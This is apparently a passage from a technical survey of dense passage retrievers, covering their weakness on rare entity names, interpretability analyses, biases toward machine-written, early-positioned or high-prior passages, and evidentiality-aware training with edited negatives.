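$$\text{score}(q,p)=\text{sim}_{\text{DPR}}(q,p)+\mu\,\text{sim}_{\text{imitator}}(q,p)$$

The weight *μ* controls the imitator's influence, and the researchers tuned it on development questions. They called the combination SPAR. Its EntityQuestions scores below are averages over all questions, not over relations, so they differ slightly from the earlier scores.

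| Retriever | Recall@20 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 56.6% | 70.1% |
| BM25 | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Imitator alone | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| DPR and BM25 combined | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| SPAR | 73.6% | 81.5% |

The imitator recovered most of BM25's advantage over DPR, so a single vector per passage can hold enough information about names for this task. But SPAR did not clearly improve on running DPR and BM25 together. Its main advantage is that it needs only one index and one search. On MS MARCO, a search took 20 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 58 for the combination. SPAR's longer vectors needed 52 GB of storage instead of 27.

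### Training on names the encoder neglects

Reddy, Sultan and colleagues (2022), in *Entity-Conditioned Question Generation for Robust Attention Distribution in Neural Information Retrieval*, looked for names within a passage that receive little attention from DPR's passage encoder. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each word contributes when the network computes the passage vector. They found the names with the most and the least attention in 20,000 Wikipedia passages and generated a question about each. The average retrieval score was slightly higher for questions about the names with the most attention (73.7) than for questions about those with the least (72.1).

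They then generated 500,000 questions about neglected names and mixed them with 500,000 ordinary generated questions. They trained one DPR model on this mixture and another on a million ordinary generated questions, before the usual training on Natural Questions. Recall@5 on Natural Questions was 67.1% with no generated questions, 68.4% with ordinary ones and 69.0% with the mixture. On WebQuestions, which none of the models had trained on, the corresponding scores were 51.6%, 53.2% and 53.9%. Most of the gain on these two tests therefore came from training on more questions, regardless of their topic.

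It is unclear how much this method would help with rare names. The researchers did not test it on EntityQuestions, and a name that receives little attention may be a famous one that the passage mentions only briefly.

### Adding knowledge about entities

In *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) gave the retriever a separate vector for each of 7.2 million Wikipedia entities instead of changing the training questions. To make each vector, they took up to 128 passages that link to the entity's article, hid the name, and averaged the vectors that BERT produced at the hidden position, so the result reflects the contexts in which the name occurs. Their retriever, KPR, uses a dictionary to find names in the question or passage and looks up their vectors. An extra layer on top of BERT then sets the weight of each vector.

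With the same training data, DPR had a Recall@20 of 56.8% on EntityQuestions and KPR had 69.4%. On Natural Questions the difference was much smaller, 79.3% against 80.7%. Within EntityQuestions, KPR did about as well as BM25 on rarer names and much better on common ones. Adding a new entity doesn't require retraining, only computing its vector and adding its name to the dictionary. The extra layer adds less than 1% to the computation, but the table of entity vectors takes up a lot of storage.

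### Why exact names can count for too much and too little

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, all six retrievers preferred the passage with the exact name, but DPR often fails to find the exact name in EntityQuestions. This may be partly because the tests measure different things. The paired passages were identical apart from the name, so even a weak response to the name would produce a consistent preference. In a full search, the right passage must outscore millions of others, including some with similar names, and a small advantage for the exact name may not be enough.

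The six retrievers also did not include DPR, and at least one of them has a base model that handles names better than DPR's. When Yamada and colleagues replaced BERT with RetroMAE, a model of the same size pretrained for retrieval, DPR's score on EntityQuestions rose from 56.8% to 70.9%.

Another possible explanation is that an encoder favours exact matches for names it represents well but loses the identity of names it represents poorly. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) argues that a single vector often keeps the type of thing a question asks for, such as a location, but fails to separate similar entities. DPR confuses similar names and does poorly on rare ones, which is consistent with this.

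Yamada and colleagues' comparison of entity vectors gives some more specific support. They gave each entity a random vector, which identifies the entity but contains no facts about it. This raised Recall@20 to 64.9%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one from informative vectors. However, this result comes from a single training run, and the dictionary adds some knowledge by linking different names to the same entity.

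Other evidence suggests familiarity with a name is only part of the explanation. DPR learned to find passages about new names after training on one type of question, and Chen and colleagues' imitator learned to match words in general. When Chen and colleagues started DPR from the imitator's weights and trained it on Natural Questions, its Recall@20 on that dataset was 78.1%, almost the same as an ordinary DPR's (78.3%) and well below SPAR's (82.2%). Ordinary training seems to have removed much of the ability to match words, perhaps because the training questions seldom require the model to tell obscure names apart.

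These experiments do not test the explanation directly. Researchers could test it by repeating the paired test with names grouped by how common they are. If encoders lose the identity of rare names, the preference for the exact name should weaken as names become rarer.

### Newer retrievers

More recent retrievers do not show DPR's large deficit on EntityQuestions. Yamada and colleagues also tested three widely available retrievers of about the same size, released between 2022 and 2024. Recall@20 was 72.4% for e5-base, 71.0% for bge-base and 70.8% for gte-base, compared with 71.2% for BM25. Adding entity vectors to bge-base raised its score to 76.8%.

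Despite the near tie, these models may still handle rare names worse than BM25 does, since better results on common names could make up for worse results on rare ones. These scores are also a weak guide to much larger retrievers such as Qwen3-Embedding. Papers from 2026, including *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* and Avigad and colleagues' work on search-by-answer bias, still describe rare names as a weakness of dense retrieval, but they cite the 2021 benchmark as evidence.

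Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, tested eight retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding and ReasonIR-8B, on randomly chosen Wikidata entities. The queries for each entity were the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on related entities. For a church called St Martin's, for example, one query was the opening paragraph of the article on Romanesque architecture. Each retriever ranked the church's own opening paragraph against those of 799 entities that had no direct link to the query in Wikidata. An entity's score was the share of its queries for which it ranked in the top 50.

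Some entities scored low with every retriever, and the researchers call these blind spots. They could partly predict an entity's score from its vector alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78, so the failures were not random. Results on three other benchmarks also improved when the researchers added Wikipedia descriptions of entities with low predicted scores to the searchable documents.

This work provides only indirect evidence about rare names. Many randomly chosen entities are probably obscure, but the researchers do not compare common entities with rare ones. A low score may also reflect a loose connection between the two articles. A paragraph on Romanesque architecture contains little that identifies one particular church, so a retriever could miss that church even if it represents the name well.

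## What the encoders and their training data reveal

In the tests so far, researchers changed a question or passage and recorded the effect on the score or ranking. Other researchers have examined the encoders to find which words a vector represents and which parts of the network respond to a cue, or have searched the training data for the origin of a preference. Many of these studies only describe the network or the data. Studies that alter something, such as an internal activation or the choice of training examples, give better evidence about causes.

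### Reading a vector as a list of words

The numbers in a DPR vector mean nothing to a human reader. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, found a way to turn the vector into a list of words. BERT, the model DPR starts from, learned language by filling in hidden words. Its prediction head takes the vector *h* at a hidden position and gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a probability:

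$$p(i)=\frac{e^{v_i^{\top}g(h)}}{\sum_j e^{v_j^{\top}g(h)}}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is BERT's stored vector for the token and *g* is a small transformation learned in pretraining. Retrieval training changes the encoders but does not use or alter this head. The researchers encoded questions and passages with DPR, passed each vector to the original head, and ranked all the tokens by probability.

The lists of top tokens make sense, even though the head was never trained on vectors that represent a whole text. For "where do the great lakes meet the ocean", the top tokens include "lakes", "shore", "ocean", "confluence" and "river".

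On Natural Questions, Ram and colleagues checked where the words that a question shares with its correct passage ranked in the lists, excluding very common words. Of these shared tokens, 63% were in the top 20 for the question and 53% were in the top 20 for the passage, compared with 16% and 8% for BERT before retrieval training. For 71% of the questions, the top-scored token in the question's list appeared in both the question and the passage. DPR never compares words directly, but its training apparently led it to represent shared words prominently in both vectors.

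The question lists also contain words that are not in the question. For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the list includes "justices" and the correct answer, "nine". This fits search-by-answer bias, which Avigad and colleagues later measured with the same kind of head.

These results do not show how often shared words mislead DPR, because the researchers looked only at questions paired with their correct passages, where a shared word is usually a useful clue. A token's rank in the list is also an imperfect guide to its effect on the retrieval score, since the head and the dot product use the vector differently.

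### Words missing from the vector

Sometimes an important word is far down the list, a problem Ram and colleagues call token amnesia. For "Where was Michael Jack born?", the token "michael" ranks low for the correct passage, even though it is in the passage's title, and DPR fails to retrieve it.

To see whether this was common, they took questions for which BM25 had a correct passage in its top five, which ensured that the question and passage shared useful words. For each pair, they found the shared token that ranked worst in the passage's word list. This token typically ranked much lower when DPR failed to retrieve the passage than when it succeeded. The result supports the idea that encoders lose the identity of some names, but is a correlation. A passage that is hard to encode for some other reason might have both a poor word list and a poor retrieval score.

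The researchers then tried adding the words back to the text vectors. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a vector that makes the head predict that token with near certainty. For each text, they summed the vectors of its tokens, giving rare tokens more weight, then scaled the sum to a fixed length and added it to the text's original vector. This doesn't require retraining the retriever.

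DPR's Recall@20 on EntityQuestions rose from 49.7% to 65.4%, close to the 66.2% that BM25 reached with the same tokens. S-MPNet, a stronger retriever, improved from 57.6% to 68.5%. On development questions, DPR reached 65.2% with the weighting and 57.7% without it.

DPR's vectors therefore lack word information that would help with rare names. But the method adds every word in the text, including those the vector already represents well, so the gain cannot be credited entirely to recovering missing words. In effect, the method resembles SPAR, which also improved DPR by adding a word-matching signal.

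### Splitting a score into pairs of words

A word list shows what one vector contains. DecompX, the method behind the analysis of 60 retrieval errors in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, shows how much each pair of words contributes to a particular score. It follows each input token's influence through the network and splits the final vector into one part per token. If the question vector is the sum of parts *a*ᵢ and the passage vector is the sum of parts *b*ⱼ, the score splits as well:

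$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_j b_j\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j a_i^{\top}b_j$$

A question of 8 tokens and a passage of 100 tokens give 800 contributions, which Fayyaz and colleagues displayed as a heatmap.

In one heatmap, "esteban gomez" in the question did not match "estevao gomes" in the passage, although both are spellings of the same explorer's name. In others, early mentions of a name contributed more to the score than later ones, and each repetition of a name raised the score. The words that answered the question contributed less than the name the question asked about.

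Such a heatmap explains one score but does not predict how the score would change if the passage were edited. Deleting a name would also change how the network processes the words around it, so the score might not fall by the amount shown for that name. Comparing the paired passages measured such effects directly.

### Comparing the two encoders

A weakness in DPR could lie in either its question encoder or its passage encoder. Li, Ma and Lin (2022), in *An Encoder Attribution Analysis for Dense Passage Retriever in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared the two by training DPR separately on five question-answering datasets and swapping encoders between the resulting models. To rate the question encoder trained on Natural Questions, they paired it with each of the five passage encoders, tested each pair on Natural Questions, and averaged the Recall@20 scores. They rated the passage encoder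 the same way, pairing it with each of the five question encoders.

On all five datasets, keeping the passage encoder and swapping the question encoder gave higher average accuracy than doing the reverse. On CuratedTREC, the smallest dataset, question encoders from other datasets did better on average than the original. The researchers point out that the passage encoder has the larger task, since it must tell 21 million passages apart. Sciavolino and colleagues' retraining experiment on birthplaces also suggests that the passage encoder matters more, because most of the improvement came from it.

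Li and colleagues also found that more training questions do not always improve the passage encoder. SQuAD has about 70,000 training questions but only 3,247 distinct positive passages, and 68% of those passages answer more than two questions. A passage encoder trained on 40% of the SQuAD questions averaged 69.2% Recall@20 across the five test sets, slightly better than the 68.5% for one trained on all the questions. The variety of passages seems to matter more here than the number of questions.

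The swapping method has limits. A DPR model's two encoders are trained together, so swapping one also breaks the match between them. Five models are also a small sample. The method cannot show which encoder makes a model sensitive to a specific cue, but researchers could find out by repeating the paired tests on the swapped models.

### Editing activations

The most direct way to find out what part of a network does is to change its output and see whether the score changes. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used this method, called activation patching, to find the attention heads in TAS-B that respond when a passage repeats a word from the question. TAS-B is a small dense retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads each, and an attention head is a unit that passes information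 between the words of a text.

One of their examples is the query "average snowfall nyc" with a passage stating that the average snowfall in NYC is 75 cm per year. They made one version with an extra "snowfall" at the end and a baseline version with the filler word "a" there, so that both had the same length. They ran the encoder on both versions and stored the activations. Then they ran it on the baseline again, but replaced one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the one from the "snowfall" version. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025), a follow-up, gives the measure of the effect as

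$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{snowfall}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the baseline scores 100, the "snowfall" version scores 102, and the patched run scores 101.5, the impact is 0.75. This means that replacing the activation is enough to produce three quarters of the increase.

The researchers found a group of heads in the earlier layers that detect repeated tokens and pass this information to later heads, which use it to compute relevance. The extra "snowfall" adds no information, so this part of the network responds to repetition whether or not it is informative. It could therefore cause the preference for repeated names in the paired tests, though nobody seems to have run the experiment with names. The researchers consider the response desirable, because a classical principle of retrieval holds that, of two equally long documents, the one with more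 occurrences of the query word should score higher.

The experiment used the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when the word was added. It therefore shows how repetition raises a score when the effect is strong, but not how often the effect is strong.

The mechanism may be less concentrated in other cases. *MechIR* (2025) added query words to 1,000 examples and found that their effect in a dual encoder was spread over many attention heads, with none dominating. In a cross-encoder, several heads responded consistently.

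Patching one component shows that it affects the score, but not how. Path patching traces the effect from one component to the next. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) used it on a cross-encoder and found a computation that resembles BM25 but also accounts for meaning. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) used it on dense retrievers, first finding the heads that most directly affect the score, then the earlier heads that feed them. Similar work on length, position or exact names would show whether these cues have separate mechanisms that engineers could adjust one at a time.

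### Machine-written text as a test of style

Even a complete account of how the network works would not explain why it learned to respond to these cues. Much of the recent work on this question concerns source bias, the tendency of retrievers to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with about the same meaning. Researchers can use a language model to rewrite a whole collection, changing its style while keeping most of the content.

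In *Data, Not Model*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine rewrites. For each question, they subtracted the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. The difference ranges from −1, if all five are machine-written, to 1, if all five are human-written.

The five retrievers trained mainly on MS MARCO relevance labels favoured machine-written text in 69 of 70 retriever–dataset combinations. The other eight, trained on a wider mix of tasks or on unlabelled text, showed no consistent preference. Huang and colleagues describe the bias in these eight models as mild, but several individual values are large. On MS MARCO, for example, the unsupervised retriever SimCSE scored 0.384 in favour of human-written text, and −0.053 after the researchers fine-tuned it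 on MS MARCO labels.

To explain this, they compared passages that annotators had marked as relevant to some question with the rest of the collection. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

The researchers computed perplexity with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and treated low perplexity as a sign of fluent text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The other measure was lexical specificity, the median IDF of a passage's words.

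On MS MARCO, the positives had lower perplexity and higher specificity, as machine-written passages do compared with human-written ones. Both differences were highly statistically significant but small. The perplexity difference was 0.21 standard deviations, so if the values were normally distributed, a random positive would have lower perplexity than a random other passage about 56% of the time. The specificity difference was 0.05 standard deviations, so under the same assumption a random positive would be more specific about 51% of the time. The perplexity difference also appeared in the other datasets where a comparison was possible, but the researchers report the specificity difference only for MS MARCO.

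The difference probably comes from how people choose relevant passages. Good answers tend to be in edited text such as news and encyclopedia articles, while the rest of a web collection includes forum posts, menus and fragments.

### How a contrastive loss picks up style

Huang and colleagues argue that a retriever trained on such data will learn to reward style, even if style has nothing to do with the answer. The contrastive loss is lowest when the score equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more common a passage is among the positives for a question than among the negatives. If *m* stands for a passage's meaning and *a* for its style, this ideal score splits into two terms:

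$$s^{*}(q,p)=\log\frac{P^{+}(m\mid q)}{P^{-}(m)}+\log\frac{P^{+}(a\mid q,m)}{P^{-}(a\mid m)}+C$$

Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives are fluent. The second term is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, for a fluent passage and −0.405 for a clumsy one, so the ideal retriever scores the fluent passage 0.81 higher. The same applies to length, position or any other feature that differs between positives and negatives.

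The argument depends on comparing passages with the same meaning, which is harder to check than it appears from the averages. If positives were more fluent only because they covered different subjects, the second term would be zero. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing each positive with a BM25 negative for the same question. The average difference between their vectors pointed in a similar direction to the average difference between machine-written and human-written versions of a passage. For most datasets the similarity was well above what random vectors would give, but this is a fairly easy test to pass because vectors from one encoder are far from random.

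### Two attempts to reduce source bias

Changing the training data is a stronger test. If the bias comes from stylistic differences between positives and negatives, it should shrink when both have the same style. In-batch negatives have the same style as positives because they are the positives of other questions. Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO with three kinds of negatives and averaged the results over the 14 datasets. The last column shows retrieval quality (nDCG@5).

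| Negatives | Source preference | Retrieval quality |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.024 | 0.475 |
| In-batch and one hard negative | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| Hard negatives only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Removing the hard negatives eliminated about three quarters of the bias but somewhat reduced retrieval quality. The result supports the explanation, though hard negatives differ from in-batch negatives in difficulty as well as style. Training on hard negatives rewritten to match the style of the positives would separate the two effects. It might also preserve the retrieval quality that hard negatives provide, although machine-written negatives can introduce surface cues of their own.

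The second method leaves the trained retriever alone and edits the passage vectors. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of human-written and machine-written passages from each dataset and averaged the differences between their vectors. This gives a direction *n*, scaled to length 1, and they removed the part of every passage vector *v* that lies along it:

$$v'=v-(v^{\top}n)\,n$$

The method barely changed average retrieval quality, but its effect on source bias, averaged over the 14 datasets, varied. The last column is calculated from the individual results and doesn't take into account the direction of the preference.

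| Retriever | Before | After | Average size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.011 | 0.117 |
| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.036 | 0.091 |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.044 | 0.055 |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.083 | 0.085 |
| DRAGON | −0.099 | −0.084 | 0.084 |

ANCE's average bias is nearly zero after the edit only because opposite biases cancel out. On the three datasets that use the MS MARCO collection, the edit turned a weak preference for machine-written text into a stronger preference for human-written text, between 0.168 and 0.270. On TREC-COVID, the preference for machine-written text became slightly stronger. The typical size of ANCE's bias therefore did not fall. The edit succeeded most clearly on RetroMAE.

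### The role of perplexity

Two months before that study, Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tracked source bias through successive stages of training. They compared how well human-written passages and their machine-written versions ranked for the same questions. The table gives the results for Contriever on a set of scientific claims and a version of Natural Questions. Each value is the difference between the two nDCG@1 scores as a percentage of their average. Positive values indicate a preference for human-written text.

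| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Then MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Then the dataset's own human-written passages | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Then machine-written versions of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever's preference depends on its training data. The very large value for NQ320K may partly reflect familiarity, because the training and test questions draw on the same collection of passages.

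The evidence from the other models is weaker. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text. Seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset favoured machine-written text after training, but in three of them training had shifted rankings the other way. Retrieval quality also fell sharply in some of these runs. One model ranked the correct human-written passage first for 21.7% of the SciFact questions before MS MARCO training and 3.0% afterwards. A percentage difference between such low scores is not very informative.

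Xion and Nejdl also tested whether perplexity explains the preference. They attached BERT's prediction head to each retriever's encoder, much as Ram and colleagues had done, and used it to measure each passage's perplexity, or how unpredictable its text was to that encoder. If low perplexity explained the preference, the version with lower perplexity should usually score higher. It did in close to half of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. For the unsupervised Contriever on SciFact, the figure was 42.2%.

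Both studies attribute source bias largely to training rather than to the basic design of dense retrievers. Huang and colleagues treat perplexity as one example of a stylistic difference that retrievers can learn during training, while Xion and Nejdl conclude that perplexity does not explain the bias.

Both findings can be true. Huang and colleagues used a separate language model to compare averages over large groups of passages, while Xion and Nejdl used the retriever's own encoder to compare two versions of the same passage. Positives can be more predictable on average even if the retriever does not use predictability to choose between two versions. It may respond to something that accompanies low perplexity, such as a formal tone or complete sentences. Xion and Nejdl's perplexity estimates may also be poor, because they used a head made for the original BERT on an encoder that retrieval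 training had changed. Neither study shows that retrievers use perplexity as a cue.

### Passages that look relevant before any question

A retriever's preference for certain styles may be part of a broader one. If annotators tend to mark certain kinds of passages as relevant, a retriever could learn to favour them whatever the question is. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) call this a relevance prior in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*

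In one experiment, researchers showed that a retriever can learn a spurious surface cue. They put the marker "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others, then fine-tuned two small models on it. In the test set, half of the relevant documents had the marker, so it was no longer informative. The trained retrievers still had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked it. BM25 showed no such effect, and neither did retrievers trained on data where the marker was equally common in both groups. Because the researchers controlled the marker, the experiment shows that its uneven distribution in the training data caused the effect, though real cues are rarely so obvious.

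They then looked for priors in existing retrievers. They took the document vectors of bge-en-icl, a retriever based on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and trained a simple classifier to predict from a vector alone whether annotators had marked the document as relevant to any question. They tested it on new documents by measuring how often it scored a relevant document higher than an unjudged one. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached about 93% on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, 76% on Natural Questions and 62% on MS MARCO, but about 50% on SciFact.

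The underlying language model already contained some of this information before retrieval training, which seems to have strengthened it. The same test on that model's vectors gave lower scores on eight of ten datasets, and the difference was clear on five.

According to a language model's descriptions, documents with a high prior tend to be self-contained summaries of well-known subjects, while those with a low prior tend to be fragments, technical details or step-by-step instructions. The way the datasets were built partly explains this. For MIRACL, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, annotators wrote questions after reading the first 100 words of an article, so the positives were usually opening paragraphs.

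On most datasets, three dense retrievers found high-prior relevant documents more easily than low-prior ones, while BM25 showed no consistent pattern. To rule out simpler explanations, Valentini and colleagues matched 1,000 high-prior Wikipedia paragraphs with low-prior ones that were similar in ten respects, including length, density of names, position in the article and perplexity. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. The dense retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs much more easily, and the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. Predictability is unlikely to explain the dense retrievers' gap, since the matched paragraphs had similar perplexity.

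Fame might explain the difference, however. The ten features do not include how well known a subject is. One matched pair, for example, consists of paragraphs about the National Railway Museum in York and a historic commercial building in New Providence, Iowa. DPR, at least, does worse on obscure names. Valentini and colleagues say their results on real benchmarks suggest, but do not prove, that the prior causes the difference.

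A relevance prior can also be useful. Advertising and broken fragments of web pages rarely answer questions, so a retriever that ranks them low will usually be right. But the prior makes the retriever worse on questions whose only good answer is in an unusual kind of passage, such as a repair guide.

### When the preference for early evidence arises

Researchers have tested the origin of position bias more thoroughly than that of any other cue. Coelho and colleagues (2024), whose results Yu and colleagues summarise, measured the bias at successive stages of training. It first appeared in contrastive pretraining on unlabelled text, and fine-tuning on MS MARCO then amplified it. Writers often put the most important information first, so a retriever can learn to favour the start of a text even without labels.

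Following a model through training shows when a preference appears, but several things change from one stage to the next. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment isolated one of them, the position of the evidence. Before fine-tuning, BERT-type models leaned slightly towards the beginning of a document, and GPT-type models leaned towards the end. The fine-tuning data could override either tendency. For example, GPT-2 had a position sensitivity index of 0.59 on the SQuAD-based test after training on examples with early evidence, and 0.08 after training on an even mix of positions.

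Attention patterns also offer evidence of how the preference works inside the network. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that, in the multilingual encoders analyzed, the token whose vector represents the whole document gave too much of its attention to the first part of the text. This is compatible with the preference coming from the data, since training sets the attention patterns.

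An even mix of questions about the beginning, middle and end of documents may be hard to obtain without deliberate effort. To build their training sets, Yu and colleagues had a language model write questions about each part, and kept those that three cross-encoders agreed were about the intended part. Of the 481,236 questions that passed, 70% were about the beginning. They had to discard most of the questions about beginnings to balance the data, and training on all the questions would probably have reproduced the bias.

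## Training on passages with the evidence removed

Researchers can discourage a retriever from relying on cues such as topic or style by training it on negatives that closely resemble the positive passage except in the evidence. The simplest such negative is a copy of the positive with the evidence deleted. The copy has the same topic and style, and often the same names, so the retriever cannot use them to reject it.

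*Sentence-aware Contrastive Learning for Open-Domain Passage Retrieval* (2021) describes an early form of this idea. Its retriever represents each sentence of a passage separately, and one of the negatives for each question is a sentence from the positive passage that does not contain the answer. Song, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Dense Retrieval with Unanswerable Counterfactuals*, edited whole passages instead. Their edited copies are counterfactual examples because a small change to the text changes the correct label from "answers the question" to "does not". Their revised version of the paper, *Evidentiality-aware Retrieval for Overcoming Abstractiveness in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), gave the method its current name, Evidentiality-Aware Dense Passage Retrieval (EADPR).

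### How often DPR prefers the edited copy

The researchers copy the positive passage and delete the sentence that contains the exact answer. For "Who died in the plane crash greys anatomy", the positive passage describes an episode of *Grey's Anatomy* called "Flight" and reports that Dr. Lexie Grey dies. Without the sentence about her death, the passage may still be about the episode but no longer answers the question. The 2024 version uses a question-answering model to find the evidence in datasets that don't mark it.

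Before training on such copies, Song and colleagues used them to test existing retrievers. Their answer-awareness rate is the share of questions for which the original passage *p* scores higher than its edited copy *p*\*:

$$\text{AAR}=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{sim}(q_i,p_i)\le\text{sim}(q_i,p_i^{*})\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the copy scores at least as high as the original and 0 otherwise. A retriever that always scored the original higher would have a rate of 100%, and one that ranked the two at random would have about 50%. The test used 1,382 questions from the Natural Questions test set. The table gives the rate for each question word and an overall average calculated from those rates.

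| Question word | Questions | DPR | DPR with EADPR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 547 | 70.0% | 80.1% |
| When | 295 | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| What | 228 | 67.5% | 77.2% |
| Where | 146 | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| How | 114 | 71.9% | 85.1% |
| Which | 41 | 73.2% | 85.4% |
| Average | 1,371 | 71.6% | 81.9% |

DPR scored the copy without the evidence sentence at least as high as the original for more than a quarter of the questions. This is a poor result because the evidence sentence often repeats words from the question, so even a retriever that only matched words would tend to prefer the original. The preference for short passages may explain some of the errors, since the copy is always shorter.

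The rate was lowest for "where", "what" and "who" questions, whose answers are often names. Song and colleagues suspect that DPR does not detect whether the relevant name is present. The rate also depended on training choices. It was higher for DPR trained with BM25 negatives than with in-batch negatives alone, and higher still for ANCE and RocketQA. It also rose with the number of training questions.

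A high rate does not prove that a retriever recognises answers. It could pass the test by scoring whichever passage contains more of the question's words higher, or by detecting the abrupt gap in the copy. Deleting a sentence of similar length that does not contain the evidence would provide a control. If the score fell as much, the retriever would be responding to the deletion itself. The researchers also warn that the rate is not well calibrated with performance on the full task.

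### Three loss terms

EADPR aims to rank each copy below the original passage but above unrelated passages. Training on the copies as hard negatives may teach the retriever to reject other passages on the right topic, because a copy is still much more relevant to the question than a random passage. To check that this order was reasonable, Song and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a separate model for comparing the meaning of texts. The copies tended to be less similar to the question than the originals were, but more similar than BM25 hard negatives.

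The first loss term is DPR's usual contrastive loss with the copy as an extra negative:

$$L_1=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}+\lambda\,e^{\text{sim}(q,p^*)}}$$

The constant *λ* limits the copy's influence. The researchers set it to 0.2 for Natural Questions and 0 for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, so on TriviaQA this term is just the ordinary loss. The second term compares the original with the copy alone:

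$$L_2=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+e^{\text{sim}(q,p^*)}}$$

The third treats the copy as a positive. Its negatives are the passages for other questions in the batch, together with the edited copies of those passages:

$$L_3=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^*)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^*)}+\sum_j\big(e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}+e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^*)}\big)}$$

The full loss is a weighted sum of the three. In the main experiments, all three terms had a weight of 1.

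If the original scores 12 and the copy scores 11.9, the second term is log(1 + e⁻⁰·¹), or about 0.64. If a random negative that scores 4 replaces the copy, the term is only about 0.0003.

Most of the training signal from the copy goes to the passage encoder. The gradient of the second term with respect to the question vector is proportional to the difference between the two passage vectors, so it is small when the vectors are nearly the same. The passage encoder is still trained to raise one score and lower the other. Since the two texts differ in only one sentence, it can do this only by giving that sentence (or the gap it leaves) more effect on the vector. The passage encoder also mattered more than the question encoder in the earlier experiments on retraining and swapping encoders.

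The second term alone would allow the copy's score to fall too far. If the copy's score dropped to 5, the second term would be only 0.0009. But if the batch also contained two unrelated passages and their copies, all scoring 4, the third term would rise from 0.0015 to 0.90. With the other scores fixed, the sum of the second and third terms is lowest when the copy scores about 8.7, roughly halfway between the original and the unrelated passages.

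### Retrieval results

In the 2023 experiments, Song and colleagues trained BERT-based retrievers on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with and without the edited copies. They used in-batch negatives alone in one set of runs and added BM25 negatives in another. The table gives Recall@k before and after adding EADPR's training terms.

| Dataset and negatives | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 | Recall@100 |
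|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, in-batch | 31.8% → 35.4% | 58.1% → 61.6% | 74.8% → 76.8% | 84.1% → 85.9% |
| Natural Questions, with BM25 | 46.6% → 48.6% | 68.6% → 69.8% | 79.7% → 80.1% | 86.3% → 86.8% |
| TriviaQA, in-batch | 38.7% → 43.0% | 62.6% → 64.1% | 74.7% → 74.7% | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| TriviaQA, with BM25 | 54.3% → 56.9% | 71.5% → 72.3% | 79.7% → 80.5% | 85.3% → 85.7% |

The copies helped most at the top of the ranking. On TriviaQA with in-batch negatives, Recall@1 rose by 4.3 points, but Recall@20 and Recall@100 did not improve. The method seems to have reordered good candidates there more than it found new ones. A reader model that takes 20 or 100 passages would gain little unless it gives more weight to the first few.

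The gains on Natural Questions were smaller when the retriever was also trained with BM25 negatives. Recall@20 then rose by 0.4 points, or about 15 of the 3,610 test questions, in a single training run. BM25 negatives also resemble the positive passage, so they probably teach some of the same distinctions. Adding them to ordinary DPR raised Recall@1 on Natural Questions by 14.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the edited copies.

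A better base model made a similar difference. In a smaller set-up, replacing BERT with coCondenser, a model pretrained for retrieval, raised EADPR's Recall@5 from 66.8% to 71.2%. The copies' main practical advantage is that they require little extra computation, since they need no second model to mine negatives and no repeated encoding of the collection, and they add no computation at search time. With the readers unchanged, the share of correct answers also rose slightly on Natural Questions.

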